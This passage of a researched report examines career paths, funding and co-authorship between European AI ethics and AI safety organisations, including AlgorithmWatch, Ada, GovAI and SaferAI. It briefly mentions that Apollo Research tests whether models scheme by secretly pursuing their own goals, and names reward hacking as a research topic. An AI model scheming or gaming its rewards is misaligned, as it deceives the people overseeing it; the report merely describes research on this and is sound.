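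Loi and colleagues next argue that a policy of preventing extinction can neglect rights, even though it seems neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Dignity and justice are hard to quantify, and whatever is hard to quantify tends to count for little in the calculations behind such a policy. On many accounts of ethics, a right limits what anyone may do to a person, and benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh it.

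For example, a government might want to read everyone's conversations with chatbots to catch the one user planning a biological attack. Someone reasoning by expected value could support this if the attack were bad enough, while a defender of rights could reject it even if it worked.

But people also have a right not to be killed, so taking rights seriously gives governments a reason to guard against catastrophe. The conflict is over measures that infringe someone's rights, and many measures that frontier-risk organisations request, such as incident reporting and published safety frameworks, don't obviously do that.

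### Who gains from the focus on extinction

Finally, Loi and colleagues make the political criticism that longtermism suits AI companies because it concerns risks that don't affect their profits. The companies keep earning unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, they can appear responsible by funding safety research, without answering for present harms.

This argument is more persuasive about research that companies choose to fund than about outside pressure on them. A six-month pause would have cost the companies money, and they are unlikely to have welcomed SaferAI's low ratings.

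Loi and colleagues' evidence on this point is also thin. They found fewer research openings on societal effects than on speculative scenarios in job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2025, but this covers only two companies at one point in time. They also describe a fellowship, funded by a foundation with roots in effective altruism, that placed someone in an American senator's office in 2022. The senator later became one of four leading the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence, but the order of events doesn't show that the fellow changed anyone's mind.

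### Tracking down nudify apps

AlgorithmWatch presents its own work as the alternative: investigations, tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and research on how people use AI in particular places. One recent investigation concerns "nudify" apps, which use AI to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. In *Let’s Stop Nudification Apps Together!*, AlgorithmWatch says the team wanted to find out how these apps spread through five very large platforms and to get the apps removed.

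The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", including effects related to gender-based violence, and to give public data to qualified researchers who study those risks. AlgorithmWatch began by requesting data on this basis in June 2025. It also asked the public to report any apps, or posts promoting them, through an online form, and started building a tool to detect more of them automatically.

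The platforms responded very differently, according to Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technology research.

| Platform | Response to the request | Early findings |
|---|---|---|
| X | Refused, and did not answer complaints | Accounts openly offered, ranked and promoted the apps |
| Facebook and Instagram | Offered access under burdensome rules, some of which make it harder to report illicit content | Meta blocked searches for words like "nudify", but other researchers still found many apps |
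| Apple and Google app stores | Gave access fairly easily | The most obvious apps were hard to find |

X said that AlgorithmWatch had failed to show a connection between its research and the risks named in the law. A project that tracks data requests had found the same wording in many of X's other refusals, which suggests a standard reply. AlgorithmWatch also reported a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and X replied that the post did not break its rules.

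The results for the app stores may be too favourable to Apple and Google. In January 2026 another watchdog found more than 100 nudify apps across the two stores, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, and each company removed more than two dozen after hearing about them. Marsh had described only early tests for very obvious apps, so both findings could be right. Similarly, reports from the public can show that an app exists but not how common such apps are, because people report what they happen to see.

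At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh called the fine a positive but hesitant step. Nothing published shows that AlgorithmWatch's complaint led to it. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give its public data to another non-profit, Democracy Reporting International, for research ahead of Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the ruling, which could encourage other researchers to sue.

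A junior researcher on a project like this would learn to tie a harm to a specific article of law, word a data request that is hard to refuse, and keep a record of every reply. Getting the evidence at AlgorithmWatch can take longer than analysing it, and a refusal to provide data can itself be a finding. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, score documents that companies have already published.

Some of this would be useful at a frontier-risk organisation. Someone who spent a year tracking nudify apps would know a good deal about how people spread and use modified image models, which is one of the problems in the paper Andrew Strait co-wrote at AISI. They would have learned much less about testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

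### The reporting fellowship

AlgorithmWatch also trains people who are not on its staff through its *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship*, which has supported 34 journalists and researchers since 2023. Fellows get money, editing and mentoring, but no employment contract. They attend at least one group meeting a month and can publish with AlgorithmWatch or elsewhere. The fifth round ran from November 2025 to May 2026, and it is unclear whether there will be a sixth.

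AlgorithmWatch says about 150 people applied for the fifth round, including engineers, lawyers and academics as well as journalists. Only seven appear in the published list of fellows. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship Stories* includes stories on predictive policing in the Netherlands, the people who label data for AI companies, and French victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

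For one story from the latest round, Carlotta Dotto, a fellow, and other journalists tested chatbots much as an AI safety researcher might. They invented three people with unexpected pregnancies and asked four leading chatbots for advice on their behalf. All four promoted information from an anti-abortion counselling service, according to openDemocracy's *AI, Abortions and India’s Cockroach Party* (2026). Another fellow published an article on the subject in German, *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (roughly "Well meant, badly informed").

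AlgorithmWatch reported that at least one in four chatbot queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website. Two Irish members of the European Parliament then wrote to Ireland's health minister (Moore, 2026, *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister*). The following month, 68 members questioned the European Commission about the same problem, and an anti-abortion group called this censorship (InfoVaticana, 2026, *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida*).

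Three invented people cannot represent everyone who asks a chatbot about pregnancy, so the one-in-four figure may not match what real users see. Still, the reporters put the same questions to several models and compared the answers, which is also the basic method of model evaluation. An evaluator at AISI might have repeated each question hundreds of times to measure how much the answers vary, whereas the journalists made their findings public within weeks of the fellowship's end.

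### Who has moved

None of the 30 fellows with published biographies lists a job at a frontier-risk organisation. Most are journalists, but they also include a software engineer, a former legal adviser in the Turkish foreign service and a researcher who had studied surveillance in schools. Four other fellows have no published biography, so between 0 and 4 of the 34 could have held such a job.

Even if it were certain that no fellow had worked at a frontier-risk organisation, this would be weak evidence about staff moves. The fellows were not staff, and a programme for investigative reporting attracts reporters, few of whom would have worked at SaferAI in any case. Many are freelancers whose biographies list publications instead of employers. Most biographies also stop at the fellowship, so they would not show whether someone joined a frontier-risk organisation afterwards.

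Neither Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann's biography nor Müller's shows a move between an AI ethics organisation and a frontier-risk organisation. They are only two of the 27 people on AlgorithmWatch's team list, far too few to support any conclusion about whom it hires.

Some fellows have links to other rights groups. Ana Ornelas, for example, works on digital rights for the European Sex Workers Alliance. It is unclear whether better-known groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights have exchanged staff with frontier-risk organisations.

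### Does the position make moves harder?

Loi and colleagues set conditions for cooperation, but they don't discuss hiring or name organisations that AlgorithmWatch would or would not work with. They are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods from any field, provided that the numbers don't crowd out justice and autonomy. They also accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, which is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed in 2019. But they think "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist calculations dominate.

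This is in tension with AlgorithmWatch's promise to engage with anyone who shows goodwill. The two are compatible if the paper is about a method of reasoning rather than everyone who works on extreme risks. In that case, a risk manager from SaferAI who had never weighed risks by the number of people who might live in the future would be welcome.

Loi and colleagues complain of an "encroachment" of effective altruist ideas, personnel and money into politics and philanthropy. An applicant whose early career had depended on that money might read this and decide not to apply to AlgorithmWatch, or might expect hard questions at interview. A frontier-risk organisation might likewise wonder whether someone from AlgorithmWatch would be happy there. These reactions are supposition, since no applicant or employer is known to have described such a case.

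In 2025 an opportunities board run by the effective altruism movement advertised AlgorithmWatch's fellowship under "AI safety & policy", a small sign that the boundary is easier to cross than the paper suggests. In its listing, *Reporting Fellowship*, the board gave the stipend as €7,400 for six months and recommended the post as a way to build skills and have a direct impact on an important cause. Applications closed on 15 September, and AlgorithmWatch published its criticism of effective altruism the same month. Nobody has published how many people applied through the board or whether any of them were accepted.

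## Job requirements, fellowships and funders on each side

Harms-focused and frontier-risk organisations look for many of the same skills, and their job adverts differ mainly in the commitments they ask for. The routes into these jobs differ more. Frontier-risk work has free courses and large paid fellowships that also help employers find staff, while AI ethics has no known equivalent of that size in Europe.

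### Four job adverts

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Head of EU and Global AI Governance* (2025) advert is for a two-year post in Brussels, leading the institute's European and international policy work. The specification for the post marks each requirement as essential or desirable. The essential ones include expert knowledge of EU digital law and a commitment to "addressing structural inequalities and injustice".

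Three frontier-risk organisations have advertised roughly comparable jobs. SaferAI's *Head of Policy* advert is probably from 2024, since it describes the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as upcoming. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *AI Policy Manager / Senior AI Policy Manager* advert is probably from 2025, and Apollo Research's *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)* advert is from 2026. Apollo is a start-up with offices in London and San Francisco that tests whether advanced models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals.

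| Employer and post | Pay | Main experience required | Commitment required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, head of EU and global AI governance | From €75,000 | Leading policy work; EU digital law | Equity; addressing structural inequalities and injustice |
| SaferAI, head of policy | €50,000 to €65,000 | French, EU or international policy; fluent French and English | None stated |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, AI policy manager | £65,388 to £93,723 | Research, policy or advocacy in AI or a related field | Strong motivation to reduce extreme AI risks |
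| Apollo Research, governance researcher | No figure | Six years' work; research that influenced a field | None stated |

All four employers want someone who can communicate clearly with policymakers. None asks for a particular degree, programming skills or experience with people whom AI has harmed, which is surprising in Ada's case. None asks for experience in the other field either, though no advert rules it out.

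An AI Act expert who spoke fluent French could plausibly have applied to both Ada and SaferAI. SaferAI listed knowledge of AI governance only as "nice to have", so applicants needed policy experience more than a background in AI safety. SaferAI's current head of policy, Chloé Touzet, came from the OECD.

Ada and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are stricter about motivation. Their requirements don't conflict, because a person can want to reduce both inequality and extreme risk. But applicants have to convince an interviewer of their motivation, most easily by pointing to previous work on the subject. Someone from AlgorithmWatch would have plenty of relevant work to show Ada but perhaps very little for the Centre.

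Pay is unlikely to be the main barrier. Ada's starting salary is close to the bottom of the Centre's range, and SaferAI offered less than either. Pay varies more among employers interested in extreme risks. In 2026, the University of Cambridge advertised research jobs at its existential risk centre for £31,236 to £46,049, while GovAI expected to pay someone £83,000 to £105,000 to run talent programmes in London. These are different jobs in different cities, so the figures show only that neither side always pays better.

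### BlueDot's course

BlueDot Impact, the charity that Jamie Bernardi co-founded, runs *Frontier AI Governance*, a free online course that introduces participants to the frontier-risk side. They need no technical qualification. The course takes about 40 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. In each of its six units, participants spend four or five hours on reading and exercises, then two hours discussing them in a small group led by someone who works in AI governance.

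In its FAQ, BlueDot answers the question of whether its course is in AI ethics by explaining that it concentrates on frontier AI and AGI. BlueDot names 25 places where former participants work, including AISI, Apollo Research, GovAI and the European Commission. None is a harms-focused organisation, but the list is publicity rather than a survey, so some former participants may well work at one.

An earlier version of the course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, offered to introduce participants to recruiters. BlueDot now tells former participants about jobs and fellowships, and has grants for people changing career. According to a summary of its website on Longterm Wiki, 25% of graduates report finding "impactful" jobs within six months. Many participants already work in policy or technology, though, and some would have found such jobs anyway.

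### GovAI's fellowships

GovAI's fellowships are much harder to get into. Its *Talent Program Manager* advert, from autumn 2026, gives an acceptance rate of around 0.5% and describes groups of 60 to 70 fellows, twice a year, in London and Washington. At that rate, 65 places would mean about 13,000 applications.

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lasts three months and pays £12,000. Applicants submit a written application, and some then take a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. Those who get through do a paid work test, followed by an interview and reference checks. GovAI looks for clear, even-handed research, relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions to pursue, and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. It doesn't require a degree.

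Fellows spend two weeks choosing a project and ten weeks working on it with a supervisor. They also attend weekly seminars, question experts, discuss one another's drafts and get advice on their next job. A separate track is for people whose main work is not research, such as communications or event staff. Its fellows work on projects that GovAI or other organisations propose, and in summer 2026 the others included AISI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026). This means a fellow can do useful work for a future employer before a job opens there.

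GovAI's published results are encouraging but based on fellows' own assessments. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* advert, around 90% of participants rated the fellowship much more valuable for their careers than what they would otherwise have done. In a survey, former fellows estimated that their time at GovAI would increase their impact on AI governance by around 40%. A better test would be to compare fellows' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

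GovAI also keeps databases of promising people, and other organisations ask it to recommend candidates, which gives it some influence over their hiring.

GovAI already has links to most of the frontier-risk organisations described so far. Besides Elizabeth Seger and Bernardi, the people with ties to it include four of the affiliates listed on its *Team* page: Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research; Hamish Hobbs and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Whittlestone is now a senior adviser; and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, who helped found GovAI.

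An affiliation is a much weaker tie than a job, and GovAI's affiliates are not all from AI safety. They include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of how rarely the two fields discuss each other's positions, and the head of ethics research at Google DeepMind. But of the people from Ada or AlgorithmWatch described so far, only Elliot Jones is known to have a link to GovAI. He probably took its summer fellowship in the middle of his time at Ada, so people can take the fellowship without giving up a career in AI ethics.

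### Routes into AI ethics

AlgorithmWatch's reporting fellowship is the closest known equivalent for newcomers, but all its rounds combined have supported fewer people than GovAI takes in a single round. Ada's Brussels post also did not require investigative reporting. The technical fellows Ada has planned for would presumably bring skills the institute lacks.

The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, started its first fellowship in November 2024. Fourteen people in eight teams investigated how large technology companies dominate the AI market. They were established researchers and investigators, so the fellowship was not much of an entry route. The fund has also trained people who already have jobs, by bringing together around 20 of the organisations it supports to share what they know about requesting data, investigating AI systems and taking cases to court.

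Newcomers to AI ethics may not need a special programme, because law, journalism, social research and human rights work are older fields with their own training. A human rights lawyer can start working on automated welfare decisions without changing profession. AI governance is newer, and few universities taught it when GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018, so AI governance organisations had more reason to train people themselves. AI ethics organisations have gaps too, and the fund has published a report on civil society's shortage of technical skills.

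### Who pays

Both sides depend heavily on charitable foundations. The Nuffield Foundation set up Ada with a commitment of £5 million. Ada's other funders include the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, whose *Nuffield Foundation* page records a two-year grant of $500,000 for Ada in 2023.

The European AI & Society Fund has also supported Ada. The fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to groups in 27 countries and recently raised €10 million in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The fund reported that it supported 60 organisations in 2025, more than half of them social and environmental justice groups.

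These grants are small for the work they support. The fund recently renewed its support for 14 organisations with €1.8 million over two years, an average of about €64,000 a year each, which is less than the salary Ada offered for one job in Brussels. Such a grant can still matter a great deal to a small employer. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* quotes one of the 14, Algorithm Audit, as saying that its grant paid for more full-time staff. Algorithm Audit has since led work on a Dutch technical standard, and SaferAI also needs people who can write standards.

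The largest known funder on the frontier-risk side is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), an American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article probably from late 2025 in the online AI publication Transformer. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Other funders of AI safety include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

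That total is worldwide, and it is unclear how much reached Europe. Even a tenth of it would exceed everything the European AI & Society Fund had awarded since 2020. The comparison leaves out the Nuffield Foundation and other funders of AI ethics, so it can't show how much richer the frontier-risk side is. It is unclear whether any European organisation receives money from both Coefficient Giving and the European fund.

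How funders spend their money may matter more for careers than how much they give. Donors close to effective altruism pay for many of the programmes that train AI safety researchers, according to Transformer. The European AI & Society Fund mostly supports organisations and their projects. In 2025, for example, it gave €2 million to 15 projects on subjects such as workers' rights and the profiling of Black and migrant communities, according to the fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable*. An organisation with a one-year project to finish probably prefers to hire someone who already knows the subject.

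Funders also introduce people to one another. About 80 people from the European AI & Society Fund's community met in Brussels in June 2025. In the fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Dunlop said that working with the social justice and digital rights groups the fund supports had taught Ada to keep people at the centre of its work. Someone who regularly attended such meetings would get to know many possible employers, but probably few frontier-risk organisations.

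### How recruitment could sort people

If a researcher at AlgorithmWatch and a former GovAI fellow were equally good candidates for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's policy job, the fellow could still gain a small advantage at each of four steps.

First, they have to hear about the job. The Centre asked readers to share its advert with their networks and offered £2,000 to anyone who referred the successful candidate, payable once the new hire passed probation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had made the same offer in early 2024. CeSIA (2026), the frontier-risk organisation in Paris, advertised three jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers to introduce suitable people. The AlgorithmWatch researcher is less likely to be in these networks.

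They might still see an advert elsewhere. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has advertised its *People Operations Manager* vacancy on a general charity job board and its *Communications Associate* vacancy on a think-tank board. Neither was a policy job, but both boards reach people with no connection to AI safety.

The requirement for strong motivation to reduce extreme AI risks might put the researcher off applying, even though the Centre encourages applications from people who don't meet every requirement. The former fellow has already applied to a programme with a similar aim, so would probably find the wording familiar.

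Third, they have to show good work. The researcher's best sample might be an investigation of nudify apps, which shows persistence and a sound grasp of EU law. The fellow might have a memo on regulating frontier models, which is much closer to what the Centre publishes. Both get the same task in a work test, but the fellow is more likely to know the arguments behind it.

Finally, both candidates need references. The fellow's supervisor may already know the person hiring at the Centre, while the researcher's editor in Berlin is probably a stranger, so the editor's praise could count for less even if it is just as warm.

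If the researcher were 20% less likely than the fellow to get through each of the four steps, their chance of being hired would be 41% of the fellow's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 20% is invented, but small differences can compound in this way even if nobody rejects a candidate for coming from the wrong field. The same applies in reverse at Ada, where the researcher's investigation and contacts would probably count for more than the memo.

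Some employers try to limit these effects. Ada recruits through Applied, an online platform meant to reduce bias, and asks every applicant to answer set questions. At GovAI, the reasoning test gives people with no contacts in the field another chance to reach the second round. But neither measure helps people who never heard about the job or decided it wasn't for them.

Recruitment could keep the fields apart, but this is unconfirmed because no employer is known to have published how many applicants came from each field and how far they got in the hiring process.

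### The criticism of field-building and the reply

The best-known study of these networks, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), describes AI safety as it was several years ago. It covers the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Career advice helped sustain the community, and its members spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

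Ahmed and colleagues began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through a fund that collapsed the same year. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said some computer science professors had taken this money as an ordinary grant, without asking what ideas lay behind it. Ahmed also said forum users had sometimes suggested playing down a project's links to effective altruism. An applicant from AI ethics who learned of such links only later might reasonably feel misled. But the grants also brought in outsiders, so the community was not completely closed.

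*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights another observation from Ahmed and colleagues' study, that the AI safety community relied heavily on trust and reputation. This could explain why a familiar referee might count for more than a stranger. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is the more closed field. Human rights lawyers and investigative journalists also rely on reputation.

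People who recruit for AI safety defend hiring people they know as efficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that recruiters have to vet a stranger from the beginning but can simply message someone they know. Many in the field also think AI will soon become much more powerful, so a slow search looks like a poor use of time. This argument is fair for a short, urgent research project but weaker for a policy job that may last for years, because checking a stranger's references would add only a few hours.

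Some of the field's organisations want to recruit more widely. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety may not achieve its aims without a broader base. GovAI says the field most needs experienced people, many of whom know little about AI governance and have no clear way in. Someone with ten years at a harms-focused organisation would fit that description well, although GovAI's advert doesn't mention AI ethics as a source of recruits. GovAI may try a programme for senior visitors and wants to find places for promising applicants it now turns away.

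## Whether separate careers widen the disagreement

Recruitment may sort people into separate careers without making the two fields disagree more. Nobody appears to have tracked the opinions of staff at organisations like AlgorithmWatch or SaferAI over time. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of academic papers, one on co-authorship and the other on what the papers discuss.

### Who writes with whom

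In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on AI's ethics or security. They kept every paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, such as "reward hacking" or "predictive policing".

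In a trial on papers with known subjects, each keyword list also let through about half the papers it should have excluded. A language model therefore read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that passed and discarded those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Authors were labelled the same way, using all their papers together. The safety category includes work on explaining a model's decisions and stopping chatbots from producing harmful text, so many of the safety authors may never have worked on catastrophic risk.

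The author network contains the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two people in the same field, a measure they call homophily. The figure is 73.5% for ties involving a safety author and 68.2% for ties involving an ethics author.

It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a tie between the fields counts once in the overall total but also appears in the totals for both safety and ethics. The percentages fit a network with 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them:

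- Safety: 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- Overall: (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, or 55.1% and 44.9% of the two groups combined. If they chose co-authors at random, about 0.551² + 0.449² = 50.5% of co-authorship ties would be within a field. The reported share is far higher, and ties between the fields are about a third as common as they would be under random mixing.

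This comparison probably exaggerates the separation, because authors are labelled by their papers and co-authors share papers. Suppose an engineer from an AI safety start-up has published only two papers, both on biased hiring software and both with a lawyer. The network would show them as two ethics authors with a tie within ethics, even though they came from different fields.

Under the stated rules, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety keywords for one to stay pure and only ethics keywords for the other. Roytburg and Miller must have used a looser rule to find any co-authorships between the fields, perhaps by putting mixed authors in whichever field they wrote about most. The looser rule hardly affects the chance figure, since the reported percentages also imply a split of about 55 to 45. A fairer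 test would label each author by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

Their second network avoids this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper gets its label from its own words. Here 71.2% of links stay within a field, compared with about 50% by chance. More than half of the links that involve a safety paper lead to an ethics paper, although random linking would put that share at about two-thirds. People tend to stay in one field, but writing in both is fairly common. Prolific authors have a large effect on this result, because someone with ten papers creates 45 links and someone with two creates one.

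Roytburg and Miller call the structure "deeply insular", yet 51% of the people in their author network are mixed. This is partly because one mixed paper is enough to change an author's label, so people with more papers are more likely to be labelled mixed. If each paper had a 9.5% chance of being mixed, the share in the whole collection, an author would need about seven papers to have an even chance of the label. Most people in the network have probably written fewer than seven, so many of them must have published in both fields. Some may have moved between closely related topics, such as from detecting hate speech (an ethics keyword) to preventing jailbreaks (a safety keyword).

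### Distances and go-betweens

Co-authors are one step apart in the network, and a co-author's other co-authors are two steps away. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of author pairs connected by a chain of a given length.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

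Only 16.9% of pairs of authors from different fields connect within five steps, whereas 21.5% would if the field labels were random. But an ethics author is more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Ethics authors seem to be further from everybody, perhaps because they work in smaller groups. At seven steps, pairs from different fields no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs from the same field.

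The 21.5% may also be the wrong benchmark. The three five-step figures, weighted by the number of pairs, average 18.6%, and shuffling labels among these authors alone should give about the same. The shuffle therefore probably included the mixed authors, who seem to be better connected. The shortfall from 18.6% is less than two percentage points. A five-step chain also passes through four other people, so it is a poor guide to who hears about a job.

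Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They found the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. For comparison, they repeated this after shuffling the safety and ethics labels, and again after randomly rewiring the ties while keeping each author's number of co-authors the same.

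| Share of chains that run through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% would carry 52.9% of the chains even if the labels meant nothing. Nearly all of this dependence would therefore exist between any two groups in the network, probably because a few senior researchers have very many co-authors. It reflects how computer scientists collaborate more than it reflects anything about AI ethics and AI safety.

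Roytburg and Miller describe the connection as extremely fragile because the top 1% carry no chains once 100 authors are removed, but the same is true in both comparison networks. They also write that connectivity falls much faster in the actual network than in the comparisons, but the top 5%'s share falls most slowly in the actual network. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging to 5% of papers, but the 88.1% in their table is for authors.

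The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that people with many collaborators do more than their share of the work across fields and that losing them would matter. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that few papers in AI ethics or AI safety engage with the other field's positions. They also looked for problems that the two fields share. They used 3,555 titles and abstracts to list 60 kinds of risk in AI ethics and 56 in AI safety, along with remedies. One of them then labelled every paper using both fields' lists, to see how often an ethics paper dealt with a safety topic or the reverse.

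The most striking overlap in methods was in learning what people value. Ethics researchers have developed ways to find out what different groups want from AI, and safety researchers train models to infer people's preferences from their behaviour or feedback. Researchers in both fields are also interested in preventing misuse and keeping systems reliable when conditions change.

Working on the same problem can lead the two fields to argue as easily as to collaborate. Of the 59 papers that discussed the other field's positions and combined both fields' concerns, 15 (25%) dealt with training models on human preferences. So did 12 of the 32 papers (38%) that confronted the other field, but only 10% of those that did not engage with it. Some of the confrontational papers question whether conflicting values can ever be combined into a single target for a model to follow. The counts are small, but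 they give reason not to assume that more contact would bring agreement.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", in which researchers set out exactly where they disagree while working together on selected problems. The researchers might hold a workshop where each side attacks the other's position, or design a test of AI models together. One problem Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest is how safeguards interfere with one another. Some methods for making language models less abusive have also biased them against marginalised groups. A safety researcher measuring the drop in abusive text could call such a method a success, while an ethics researcher measuring the bias could call it a failure. A company could learn only from a joint study whether a different method would avoid the trade-off.

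Another suggestion is public oversight, including audits and incident reporting. Among the papers that bridged the fields, it came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers but only one of the 21 ethics papers. This is surprising, because auditing is an established part of AI ethics. Ethics researchers may well discuss auditing often without connecting it to AI safety.

The papers that engaged with the other field at all rarely rejected its concerns outright. A language model recorded 1,254 stances that these papers took on particular risks and remedies. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and disputed it in 1.4%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check these stances against an independent human reading. If they are roughly right, the two fields disagree more about which dangers should come first than about whether the other side's dangers exist.

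### Why neither study covers policy staff

Neither study compared authors by country or recorded whether they worked for a think tank, a university or a company. Both left out the policy reports that Ada and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience publish.

Co-authorship is also a poor proxy for employment. A technical paper like the one Andrew Strait co-wrote at AISI would give him ties to 21 people in a co-authorship network, while years of writing policy reports at Ada might give him none. Both studies could miss someone who moved from AlgorithmWatch to SaferAI, and they could link two researchers who wrote a paper together but never considered changing jobs.

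Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers to calculate homophily, so their figure of 83.1% can't show whether the gap between the fields is widening or narrowing. The number of papers in their collection more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, and the researchers who joined in that period may differ from those already there.

### Three possible causes

If a survey found that staff at harms-focused and frontier-risk organisations held very different views, separate careers might have caused the difference, or people who already disagreed might have chosen separate careers. Funders might also have caused both the separate careers and the difference in views, by paying for two sets of jobs and expecting different work from each.

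Career choice alone could produce a large gap in views between the two kinds of organisation. Suppose 100 people start work in AI policy, of whom 50 think present harms are more urgent and 50 think extreme risks are. In each group, 40 join an organisation that shares their view and ten join one that does not. On the first day, 80% of staff at the harms-focused organisations put present harms first, compared with 20% at the frontier-risk organisations, a gap of 60 percentage points without anyone having changed their mind.

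Five years later, the figures might be 90% and 10%. Colleagues may have persuaded some of the minority, but the gap would also grow if people in the minority felt out of place and left. In that case, separate careers would have widened the gap without changing anyone's opinion. A survey of current staff could not show which had happened.

There is some weak evidence both that staff disagree before they join and that their separate careers widen the disagreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both ask applicants for a commitment before they start, which suggests that at least some of the difference exists beforehand. Their staff also learn different skills and read different research. A researcher who spends years interviewing people about wrongly stopped benefits has good reason to take such cases seriously but few occasions to examine a risk model closely.

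Jess Whittlestone's career is weak evidence against the idea that employers strongly influence which AI issues researchers care about. More than a year after joining a frontier-risk organisation, she was still warning that inequality got too little attention. Similarly, Matt Davies took up the topic of gradual disempowerment without leaving Ada. But these two are a biased sample because they are known partly for combining the fields, and nobody would have noticed a researcher who quietly lost interest in the other field.

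Money could produce disagreement even among people who would otherwise get along. Two organisations that apply to different funders each have a reason to stress the danger their funder cares about. If both ask a government for the same limited budget, they become competitors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think private funding and lobbying may be among the main causes of open confrontation, but they did not study either.

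The three causes could also reinforce one another. For example, a funder might create jobs that attract people who share its concerns, and those people might later advise the funder on what to support. It would then make little sense to ask which cause came first, but it would still be useful to know which is easiest to change.

Bristow and colleagues give a reason to worry about sorting, whatever its cause. Political scientists and scholars of conflict have long treated the sorting of opinions into two exclusive groups as a warning sign of destructive conflict. When nearly everyone who holds one view belongs to the same group, outsiders can stereotype them more easily, and fewer people hold a mix of views that could help the groups understand each other. Bristow and colleagues point to the debates over climate change and Covid-19, where division weakened the response. Those disputes are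 much larger and more partisan than one among a few hundred specialists, so the comparison may not hold.

One proposed remedy is to put both concerns in the same institution and give each its own team. AISI came close to this when it set up its societal resilience team alongside its work on loss of control. Under this arrangement, nobody has to change fields, and staff can still hear the other team's concerns.

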